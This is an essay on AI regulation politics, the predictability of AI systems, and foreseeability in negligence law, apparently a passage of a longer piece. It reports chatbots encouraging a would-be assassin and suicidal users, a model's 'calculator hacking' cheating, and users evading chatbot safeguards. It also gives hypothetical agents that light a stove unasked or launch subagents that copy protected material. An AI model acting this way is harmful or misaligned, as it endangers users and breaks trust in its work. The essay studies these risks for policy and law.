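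Republican leaders were suspicious of calls to regulate AI. President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many companies "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. He didn't say which companies he meant or what they hoped to gain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests they may want to cement their market position and keep out new competitors.

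It is reasonable to suspect this of any industry that asks for rules. The request alone doesn't show what kind of rule a company wants, but legislators can check the text of the proposal. For example, a rule that applies only above a very large amount of computing leaves most start-ups alone, while one that requires every developer to employ fifty compliance officers would protect the biggest firms.

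David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, proposed a different test. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But this test would condemn sincere companies along with cynical ones, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone, just as someone can support a tax without sending the government extra money. It is still reasonable to expect people who say the danger is months away to sacrifice something voluntarily. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained in mid-September that nobody had named a single model that would be delayed.

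At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, though Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the promise to cost much.

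In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the 14 days were so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to about 50. He now considered 85 a more accurate figure for the proposed speed, and he wanted the car to stop.

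Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that reaching the critical level would take six more generations of models after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six of the 14-day waits in the voluntary promise would add up to 12 weeks. Six of the 60- to 90-day waits in the legal proposal would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. The legal proposal is therefore a serious attempt at what the September essay describes, while the voluntary promise is mostly a demonstration.

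### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, has lobbied for self-serving regulation, and is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

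A company can warn about a technology while racing to build it without contradicting itself. It may think that nobody should build the technology but that, if somebody is going to, it should be the one. Anthropic's warning to investors about losing to its rivals fits this view, and a law that binds every company would remove the pressure from rivals. But Anthropic also wrote in June that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", which makes it harder to excuse racing as a response to something that would happen anyway. If Anthropic is right, the companies doing it, including Anthropic, are choosing to.

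The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about AI. One is Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which wants an international off switch for AI development. Another is Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" helped found effective accelerationism, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Soares presumably thinks Anthropic is moving too fast, while an accelerationist is more likely to object to its support for regulation and its claim to moral authority. By signing, both endorse the charge of hypocrisy but not any particular policy.

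Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also uses language strategically. It says openly that the coalition was challenging the company's "safety" branding ahead of its share offering, when the charge would attract the most attention. The timing is not evidence for or against the charge. The charge could also be true even if Anthropic is safer than its competitors, and the statement doesn't compare them.

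### Calls for a halt

People who want to stop AI development usually begin by denying that it is inevitable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter that Musk signed. It asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It noted that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

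Showing that AI isn't inevitable shows only that people could stop it. Someone who recommends stopping must also believe that the danger outweighs the benefits that would be lost or delayed, including cures for diseases, and that either rivals would stop too or the country that stops would be safe even if they didn't.

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals would not comply. No leading company paused in 2023, which is good evidence against relying on voluntary pauses but weaker evidence about treaties, since nobody signed one. Most advocates of a halt don't want one country to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

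Amodei objected in January that nobody could enforce such an agreement. His plan now needs much of the same enforcement, because its third step requires governments to check that their rivals are slowing down. A ban on training runs above a certain size would probably be easier to check than a limit on how fast models improve, just as it is easier to see whether a car is parked than to judge its speed. A halt is harder to achieve mainly because fewer governments would agree to give up that much.

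Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. A country that signed a treaty and then ran a secret project with few chips might progress at a quarter of the usual speed. If inspectors took two years to find the project, the country would have gained six months. That might be tolerable if the other countries could restart quickly, but not if a six-month lead were enough to win a war. Inspectors would find the project sooner if advanced chips reported their location. Astral Codex Ten expects this to be among the next things safety campaigners ask for.

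Cheating would also get easier as computing became cheaper, so a treaty would probably only cause a delay unless inspections became increasingly intrusive. Its supporters would have to say what to do with the extra time, which is the question Amodei asked about 2023.

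## What can and cannot be predicted about AI systems

Any plan to pace AI development depends on someone being able to predict roughly what the next models will be able to do. Yet AI companies say that nobody can predict how their models will behave. Both can be true, because "predicting AI" can mean any of five things.

| What someone might predict | Example: a chatbot that teenagers use | How well people can predict it |
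|---|---|---|
| Average performance as computing power grows | How accurately the next version will predict text | Very well, near the range developers have tested |
| The date of a particular ability | When its voice will pass for a human one | Sometimes, but often years out |
| A single output | What it will say to one girl on Tuesday night | Hardly at all |
| The kind of harm it may cause | That it will sometimes encourage a user who talks about suicide | Often well, and years ahead |
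| Effects on society | Whether teenagers will have fewer friends in 2035 | Poorly |

Arguments that equivocate on "unpredictable" usually confuse the third row with the fourth.

### A chatbot and a distressed teenager

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random from those it rates as likely. The same question can therefore get different replies, and a small change in wording can change the reply a lot.

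In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill 19-year-old, told a companion chatbot he had created on the app Replika that he was an assassin. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the chatbot replied "I'm impressed", called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

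Nobody could have predicted those replies word for word, but people already knew that a chatbot might agree with a disturbed user about killing. In October 2020, the French health company Nabla published a test in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, advised a pretend patient to commit suicide. DeepMind researchers published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* in the same month as Chail's conversations. It listed 21 risks, including that people who treat a chatbot as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely.

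In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, and in April 2025 a 16-year-old in California did the same after months of talking to ChatGPT. Both deaths came more than three years after Nabla's test, though how far the chatbots contributed is a separate question.

A developer can also estimate how often something will go wrong without knowing when. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. On average, it will give one harmful reply a day. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63 percent on any given day and 99.9 percent over a week.

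In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines can't foresee what the machines will do, which leaves a "responsibility gap" when something goes wrong. He was right about single actions, but his argument is much weaker for kinds and rates of harm, because makers can study those before selling a machine.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure a language model's average performance by its loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow. The basic form of such a scaling law is

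L(C) = L∞ + k / C^α

where C is the computing power used in training, L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, k is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor, though they expected the curve to flatten eventually, and they put α at about 0.05 for computing. At that rate, ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The gains are small but very regular, and some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one.

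*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the power law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, since the slope can differ between experiments. Based on the first version of the law, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers put most of their extra computing into bigger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later, another team found that models and data should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had been training their models on too little text.

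Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a reliable scaling curve requires trying many combinations of training settings for each size of small model. With only 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Even then, small errors grew when they extended the curve to larger models.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

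People outside AI companies mostly want to know whether a model can do arithmetic, write programs or help someone make a weapon, and a smooth fall in loss doesn't show when it will learn to do any of these. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, an Anthropic paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (February 2022), made this point. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. The paper compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

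Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed dozens of examples. Experts had already misjudged one of them. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause, but Google later passed the test with a larger model of the same general type.

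Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The score appears to jump even though the underlying skill improved evenly. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that is right once in 200 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, the jumps they examined mostly disappeared.

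*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that one of those measures, the Brier score, can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. For example, on a test with four options per question, one model might always assign all its probability to the first option and another might divide it evenly among the four. Both would be right a quarter of the time, but the Brier score would give the second model half the error of the first. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear together on several continuous measures, which all-or-nothing marking can't explain.

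*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail test but gradually on a finer one. For policy, the answer depends on how the ability is used. A bank can't rely on a program that gets four digits out of five right, so for the bank the ability does arrive suddenly. But a regulator may get some warning from a finer measure if it shows the skill improving.

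Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about most of the published examples, so safety campaigners who cite those examples have weak evidence that dangerous abilities appear without warning. Their opponents overreach if they conclude that there will be no surprises, because smooth improvement gives warning only if someone is measuring the right thing. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six of their own tasks improved well before the scores did, but they still couldn't predict when the scores would rise.

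### Forecasting abilities before training

Recent attempts to forecast particular abilities have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse as the loss improved or followed no trend. On one test of common sense, scores improved smoothly in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise observes that accuracy often follows a power law in controlled experiments but frequently doesn't in realistic ones. Forecasting is difficult partly because further training after the main run can bring out abilities that can't be predicted from the original computing budget.

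Researchers can also try to predict abilities by watching a model's internal parts while it trains. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and waited for each to learn to continue patterns from earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed first. The models developed this component in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the ability, typically about 15 percent of the training run earlier. But in ten other runs, in which the models couldn't gain the ability, the same signal gave a false alarm every time until Howe added a further condition. Howe claims success only for small models and abilities whose early signs researchers already know.

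Simple trend lines may do better for the strongest models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to estimate how highly users would rate future models, then used those ratings to estimate test scores. In February 2025, it forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the programming problems in the SWE-Bench Verified test. The best published result that January was about 81 percent, which is close for a forecast made 11 months ahead.

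### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Once a model exists, developers can sample its behaviour instead of extrapolating from smaller models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies, then checked after the release how often each occurred with real users.

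When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the categories covered by both methods, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent. The simulation was worse at predicting the rates themselves. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking, a form of cheating, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over all 20 categories, its forecasts of the rates were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

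That last result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the rates hardly changed, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. Williams and colleagues also trace most of the largest errors to how they simulated the model's tools, and they think engineers can improve that simulation. They found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but they worked this out when they already knew about the behavior.

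Very rare behaviour is harder to predict. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method loses precision as events become rarer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues address this by estimating how close each test question comes to producing a harmful reply, even if it never does so in the test, and extrapolating from the riskiest questions. From a few hundred questions, they could usually forecast the worst risk among tens of thousands to within a factor of ten. This is crude, but it can distinguish a weekly failure from one expected once in several years.

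### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had estimated that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. That revenue was $100 billion by July.

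The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

Some errors went the other way. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment or economic output so far. Todd chose which predictions to revisit, and some were informal, but the gap between 32 and 94 percent is too large for generous marking to explain.

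By early September, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, and people who make loud predictions tend to overshoot. Five cases are also far too few to describe forecasters in general.

One of the four misses shows how people confuse what AI can do with the effects it will have. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Programs did learn to read many kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed radiologists, who do much more than read scans. The effects of AI depend on what employers, patients and governments do with it, which test scores don't measure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,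 expect AI to affect society much as earlier technologies did, but even they title one section "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

### Why surprise about speed is different

A company might cite these missed forecasts to show that nobody could have foreseen the harm its product caused, but a forecast can correctly identify a danger and still get the date wrong. A company that expected the danger to arrive later may have been unprepared, but it can't claim that it had no idea the danger was coming.

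Mistakes about how fast AI will develop or spread still cause harm. Safeguards may be unfinished when a system gains a new ability. If a chatbot attracts ten times as many users as its developer planned for, it will give about ten times as many dangerous replies, assuming the rate per user stays the same. Since most forecasters have expected slower progress than occurred, the sensible correction is to prepare earlier.

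Harm can follow soon after a warning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 researchers, several of them from OpenAI, warned that criminals could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who had telephoned him pretending to be his boss at the parent company. The company's insurer said the fraudster had used AI to imitate the boss's voice.

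Researchers have published so many long lists of risks that almost any harm can be matched to a warning after it has happened. Some listed risks never amount to much, and a vague entry such as "AI may hurt vulnerable people" would fit many different events. A warning is better evidence that a harm was predictable if developers could have learned from it what to check. Nabla's test meets this standard, since any company with a chatbot could have typed in the same question. A new kind of harm may also be missing from every list, and this is likely to happen more often the faster AI gains abilities.

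### Confident about benefits, unsure about harms

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that the mixture of predictability and surprise would encourage companies to build large models. Scaling laws "de-risk investments" in these models, while the consequences of releasing them remain hard to anticipate. People can then fail the symmetry test by describing the benefits as nearly certain and the harms as unknowable.

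Some confident forecasts of benefits have been accurate. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could come up with new insights, and it did. Not all AI executives call the harms unknowable, and Amodei has published long and fairly specific forecasts of them.

Developers can reasonably claim to predict benefits better than harms. They choose the benefits they want, train their models to provide them and measure the results. Claimed benefits are also usually averages, so AI can save doctors an hour a day on average even if it saves them no time on many days. A serious harm may require only one user among a hundred million, with an illness the developer knows nothing about. Some users also deliberately look for ways around the safeguards. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get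 it to discuss any subject.

Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 test conversations with a companion chatbot and finds that 7,000 helped the user and 3 encouraged self-harm. The share of helpful conversations is almost certainly between 69 and 71 percent. The harmful share is much less certain. If the chatbot has a million similar conversations a day, the best estimate is 300 harmful ones, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 60 to 880. The developer does know more about the benefit than about the harm, as the defence holds. But even the low end of that range is dozens of harmful conversations a day, so the developer can't call them unforeseeable. Finding none in the test wouldn't rule out harm, because there could still be up to about 300 harmful conversations a day.

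The defence also fails for the largest benefits, because they depend on other people as much as the harms do. A drug designed by AI still needs trials, a regulator's approval and doctors who prescribe it. If harms can't be predicted because they depend on millions of strangers, forecasts of cured diseases and faster economic growth should be equally doubtful.

The same ability often produces both benefits and harms. A model that finds security flaws for the people who maintain a program can also find them for thieves, so a developer who expects only the first use needs to explain what will prevent the second. Ganguli and colleagues point out that toxic output can increase with scale alongside useful abilities. Some ignorance also results from developers' choices about which harms to test for and how much to give up to make a system easier to understand.

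Some people who warn about AI predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it. MIRI, for example, thinks superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, but doesn't claim to know how. This form of argument is reasonable, since Deep Blue's engineers also expected it to win without knowing its moves. But they had built it to win, whereas people disagree about what a superintelligent system would try to do. MIRI therefore needs evidence about the system's goals as well as its abilities.

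## Foreseeability in negligence and product liability law

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care owed to the injured person. In American law, a negligent defendant usually doesn't have to pay for unforeseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not have anticipated. A person can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it, and the court in an accident case has to decide which kind of foresight matters. Lawyers can describe most accidents so that anyone would have anticipated them, or so that nobody would have, and each side argues for the description that helps it.

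### What a plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff, the injured person who sues, must prove five things.

| Element | What she must show | Who usually decides | What must be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed her reasonable care | Judge | In most states, some risk of harm, though courts differ on how specific it must be |
| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would | Jury | Some risk serious enough to call for more care |
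| Factual cause | She would have escaped the harm if the defendant had been careful | Jury | Nothing |
| Proximate cause | The harm was not too remote from the risk the defendant created | Jury | Harm of the same general kind |
| Injury | She suffered harm that the law compensates | Jury | Nothing |

A judge can also decide breach or proximate cause when the evidence allows only one reasonable answer. Companies care especially about duty, because if a judge finds there was none, the case ends before a jury hears it.

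Breach depends on the risk someone took, not on how things turned out. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless, even though they owe very different damages.

The standard is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a defendant's own surprise is no excuse. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, illustrates this with an English case from 1837. A man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to understand the danger, but the court made him pay anyway. If an AI developer says its system's behaviour astonished its own engineers, that therefore doesn't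 settle whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen it.

### Palsgraf

The most famous American case on foreseeability began when a man carrying a package jumped onto a moving train in New York. Two railway guards knocked the package onto the rails while helping him aboard. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper and full of fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

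New York's highest court ruled against Palsgraf by four votes to three. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928) wrote for the majority that the guards may have been careless towards the man with the package but not towards her, because nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to someone so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. On this view, a defendant owes a duty of care only to people it could foreseeably harm, and a judge can dismiss a claim by anyone else.

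William Andrews, dissenting in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, argued that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the whole world. Because the consequences of an act never end, he used proximate cause to limit which ones a person is liable for. Courts would set that limit by considering foreseeability, distance, time and how directly one event led to the next. He admitted that the line was somewhat arbitrary and called drawing it "practical politics" rather than logic.

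The two judges also described the accident differently. Cardozo started from a harmless-looking parcel, which nobody would expect to injure someone across the platform. Andrews started from the explosion, after which an injury 25 or 30 feet away is no surprise. When Palsgraf's lawyers asked for another hearing, the New York Court of Appeals replied in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928) that the result would have been the same if she had stood nearer, because nobody knew the package contained explosives.

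Even the majority opinion in Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad doesn't require a defendant to foresee exactly how an accident will happen, as long as the possibility of an accident was clear. A company that connects an AI agent to a stove knows much more about the danger than the railroad's guards knew about the parcel of fireworks.

### How the states differ

Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, thinks Cardozo was trying to make decisions more predictable by moving them from juries to judges. If so, the results have been disappointing. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, surveyed every American jurisdiction and found that nearly all courts consider foreseeability when deciding on duty, but they disagree about what must be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers emphasize foreseeability of the harm, of harm to the particular plaintiff, of the risk, or foreseeability in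 general. Most examine the facts of the individual case, and only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general type of risk.

A few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed foreseeability from duty and left it to the jury at the later stages. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, recommends this. According to Abungu, Kentucky moved in the same direction in 2013 because its judges had been dismissing too many cases early. A case that would reach a jury in Arizona could therefore end with a judge's ruling in New York, where courts still examine the details at the duty stage.

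### The level of description

The level of description is how generally or specifically a court describes a harm when it asks whether the harm was foreseeable. In *Figuring Foreseeability*, Owen (2009) collects pairs of cases in which courts seem to have disagreed mainly about the level of description. A Maryland court held that nobody could have foreseen an accident involving children and a petrol can without a childproof cap, because the label warned against keeping it in living areas. A Wisconsin court thought it foreseeable that curious children would taste the petrol or pour it out while pretending to run a filling station. A Michigan appeals court held in 1985 that the owner of a vacant building should have expected criminals to use it, but held in 1988 that an assault in a vacant building was unforeseeable.

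Owen quotes the old complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing", but he defends the concept because it makes little sense to blame people for harm they could not have contemplated. Without foreseeability, courts would also have no obvious reason to limit people's responsibility for the endless consequences of their actions.

In *United Novelty v. Daniels*, a 1949 Mississippi case, a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a small room with a lit gas heater. According to his family's lawyers, a rat living in the machine got soaked, ran to the heater, caught fire and ran back, igniting the petrol vapour. The explosion killed him. The employer had to pay damages because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using petrol near a flame, even though nobody could have predicted the rat. Rane applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that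 if developers know their systems sometimes behave erratically, the particular form of the next failure shouldn't affect their liability.

Lawyers may have given the rat too much weight. Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case* points out that anyone who saw the rat would probably have died in the explosion, and that the court called the rat inconsequential. The employer lost because there was no evidence that it had warned the man about using petrol near a flame or enforced any rule against doing so. This reading makes the case more useful for AI because it shows how the court chose a level of description. The employer's mistake was to allow petrol near a flame, so the relevant harm was a fire or explosion, however it started.

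In Abungu's modern version, an AI agent controls a home's thermostats, kitchen appliances and electric stove. While the resident sleeps, it switches on the stove, which ignites something nearby, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. The plaintiff will call this a fire from an autonomous appliance, which any developer could have foreseen. The developer will describe the exact chain of events, which nobody would have predicted. For example, the agent might have had instructions to keep the kitchen above 16 degrees, lost contact with the boiler at 3 a.m., concluded that the stove was a source of heat, and turned on the one burner with a tea towel lying on it.

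Neither description helps much in judging the developer. The plaintiff's would make a fire foreseeable to anyone who sells stoves, and the developer's would make almost every accident unforeseeable, including ordinary car crashes. A better description is that the agent might turn on something that gets hot when nobody was watching. A developer could have anticipated this, and it suggests precautions such as requiring the resident's confirmation or cutting the power after ten minutes. Courts don't have to choose the description this way, but one that suggests a precaution at least connects the foreseeable risk to what the defendant did wrong.

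A developer may also switch between general and specific descriptions. If it advertises that its agent can safely run a kitchen, it makes a general prediction about thousands of situations it has never examined individually. If it then insists in court that a harm was foreseeable only if the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, it fails the symmetry test.

### The argument that opacity defeats foreseeability

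Several legal scholars have argued that AI makes foreseeability unworkable. Ryan Calo wrote in 2015 that the emergent behaviour of complex robots challenges rules built on foreseeability, and Matthew Scherer described unpredictability as a central problem for regulating AI in 2016. Yavar Bathaee developed the argument in 2018, writing that AI systems find patterns in huge datasets, reach solutions that people wouldn't think of, and rely on relationships among too many variables for anyone to picture. He asked how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't.

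Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry about AI agents that create other agents. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches subordinate agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Because the user never asked for this, the developer never saw the request, and nobody can sue the software, the system's autonomy shields everyone involved from liability.

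These arguments combine three problems:

- **Prediction.** Nobody could have known beforehand that the system would do this.
- **Proof.** Nobody can reconstruct afterwards why it did.
- **Control.** The system acted on its own, so its maker and user didn't cause the harm. This is the autonomy defence.

Opacity mainly makes proof difficult. Doctors knew that aspirin could make the stomach bleed before scientists worked out how it relieves pain, which took until about seventy years after it went on sale. Similarly, a developer can measure how often an agent turns on appliances without being asked, even if the developer can't explain any single instance. The defence that a system acted autonomously is weak when its autonomy is what made it risky.

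Scherer's and Bathaee's arguments are stronger when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to consider, or when a plaintiff can't find out what the developer did wrong. But the right solutions to these problems are narrower than abandoning negligence.

### Replies from defenders of negligence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to describe AI risks broadly when they consider proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch similarly argues that only the category of harm needs to be foreseeable, and that negligence law needs adjustments rather than an overhaul. The burning rat case supports both of them, but the results of their proposals would depend on how broadly courts define the category. It could be as broad as "injury caused by software", which would include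 almost any harm from an AI system, or as narrow as "a self-driving car mistakes a lorry for the sky".

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence because it is flexible. The same AI model may write software, give medical advice and run a sales department, and someone may steal it before its developer sells it. A general duty of care can cover all these situations, while specialized rules tend to omit some.

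He would change negligence law in two ways. First, he wants a malfunction doctrine, under which a plaintiff could reach the jury just by showing that the model behaved in a clearly faulty way, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would help with the problem of proof, because the plaintiff wouldn't need separate evidence of what the developer did wrong. Second, he would extend the duty of care to some harms that negligence law mostly doesn't cover. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim because the loss is purely financial, even though a human salesman who did the same would be liable.

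A malfunction doctrine works best when everyone can recognize a malfunction. It would cover Abungu's stove but would be harder to apply to a medical AI system that recommends a risky treatment and turns out to be wrong, since good doctors do that too.

### Abungu's argument from abstraction choices

Abungu thinks these replies explain how courts could hold developers liable for unpredictable systems but not why they should. He argues in four steps that courts should do so because developers made the systems unpredictable.

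1. Engineers work by abstraction, which means describing a component only by what goes in, what comes out and how the two are related. For a coffee machine, water and beans go in and coffee comes out. Where the beans come from is somebody else's problem.
2. Engineers decide what to leave out, and they do so for reasons such as efficiency, marketing and existing law.
3. AI developers could use decision trees or written rules, which people can follow. They choose large neural networks because these perform better, and they accept that nobody can fully interpret the result. They also choose to give up direct control. In reinforcement learning, for example, they specify what earns a reward and let the system work out how to get it.
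4. Opacity and autonomy are therefore results of abstraction choices, meaning design decisions that give up interpretability or direct control in exchange for performance. It would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability that they created.

He adds that courts have long given physical injury more weight than financial loss, and that liability gives companies a reason to be careful.

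Abungu also answers three objections. The first is that unpredictability is intrinsic to these systems, and he replies that developers could reduce it by thinking more carefully about what they leave out. The second is that companies spend money on making their models easier to interpret, which he considers an after-the-fact repair that they rank below performance. The third is that nearly every developer uses similar methods, but American courts have held that an industry's normal practice can be negligent.

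From this he derives a three-part proposal for cases in which an autonomous agent injures someone and the victim sues its developer:

1. Courts should keep existing rules on foreseeability where they already help plaintiffs. Oregon, for instance, effectively presumes that a duty exists.
2. Elsewhere, judges should decide on duty by broad category. Any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent would count as foreseeable. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but allow exceptions for reasons of policy, only something extraordinary, such as a threat to national security, would justify an exception.
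3. Juries should continue to examine the detailed facts when they decide on breach and proximate cause.

In his other example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state where courts examine details at the duty stage, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this particular error, and a judge might dismiss the case. Under the proposal, the case would instead go to a jury, which could still decide that the developer had been careful.

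### Testing the proposal

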